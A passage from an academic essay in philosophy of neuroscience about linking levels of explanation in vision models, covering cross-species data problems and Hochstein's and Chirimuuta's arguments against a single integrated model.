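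The number of units doesn't affect the learning curves, but it matters when parts fail. With many units in each group, the model kept working after the researchers removed some of them or added noise, whereas a model with one unit per cluster would lose the whole cluster if that unit failed. The lower level therefore also explains how the model tolerates damage and noise, while preserving the earlier explanation of learning.

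SUSTAIN-d is still far from biologically realistic, since its units have no spikes or receptors. It reproduces behaviour, but that doesn't establish that hippocampal cells adjust to one another in this way. Its method would suit vision well, though. Researchers could replace only the V4 stage of a network with a more realistic circuit, check that the network still recognises objects and makes the same mistakes, and then test the new circuit's predictions about damage or drugs.

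### Mouse cells and monkey choices

Any attempt to join the levels of vision must combine data from different species. Most of the cellular data come from mice, in which researchers can manipulate genes and neurons and record neural activity on a large scale, while most of the data on object recognition come from monkeys and people. A type iv model built from the data now available might attach mouse synapses to macaque visual areas and test the result against human choices.

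A model of macaque V1 that borrows parts from cats and mice might work, but it could describe no actual animal. The inputs to V1 cells are arranged differently in cats than in mice, and mice lack the orderly map of preferred angles that primates have. If the model failed, researchers would not know whether they had misunderstood the mechanism or combined parts of two different ones. Even if it succeeded, they would need to check that the borrowed parts exist in the macaque.

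The same problem affects linked models, because one level constrains another only if both belong to the same mechanism. The MICrONS rule about which neurons connect comes from mouse visual cortex, so it is evidence about macaque V1 only to the extent that the two species are alike in this respect. Recording from and mapping a small piece of monkey cortex might help the study of recognition more than a larger map of mouse cortex.

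### Should the models ever merge?

Eric Hochstein argues that a complete account doesn't have to integrate all the levels. Every model leaves things out and makes assumptions suited to its purpose, and the assumptions of two good models may contradict each other. The simplified Allen Institute simulation treats a neuron as a point, while the detailed one includes its branches. They can't both be literally true of the same cell, but both are useful. In Hochstein's view, the whole collection of models provides the explanation, and no single model has to contain everything the others do.

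Chirimuuta gives a reason to expect this situation to last. The brain is so complicated that even with faster computers, scientists will have to decide what to ignore, and they decide according to what they want to do. Someone designing a visual prosthesis needs to know which currents make a person see a shape, while someone designing a drug needs to know about receptors. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on levels of explanation, Robertson and Wilson (2024) report a related warning from Chirimuuta that even if scientists find it helpful to explain things at several levels, it doesn't follow that nature itself has those levels.

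These are good objections to the ideal of one final model. Even a type iv model would leave out much of what happens in a brain, and what it left out would depend on its builders' interests. But not every disagreement between models can be put down to their different purposes. If two models of V1 predict different firing rates for the same cell and the same image, at least one of them is wrong about that cell, even if both are useful.

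Robertson and Wilson think that explanations at different levels usually complement each other, whereas those at the same level tend to compete. A lightning strike and a discarded match are rival explanations of a bushfire, but lightning and climate change are not. In vision science, explanations at different levels can be rivals too. The more a V1 cell's own voltage fluctuations explain why its tuning stays narrow at high contrast, the less inhibition from other cells is needed to explain it. Researchers discovered this only by comparing the two explanations, so it would have been a mistake to use each model only for its own purpose.

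Robertson and Wilson also say that completely understanding a phenomenon requires grasping all the explanations of it. A person could do that with a set of models that fit together. For object recognition, a model of receptors could supply synaptic strengths to a model of cells, which could supply firing rates to a model of IT. A linear readout could then turn IT's activity into a choice. Where two levels affect each other within a few milliseconds, as NMDA receptors and membrane voltage do, their models would have to run as a single model. Elsewhere the models could remain separate, and researchers could check each link by intervening on the lower-level part and measuring the quantity that the models share.
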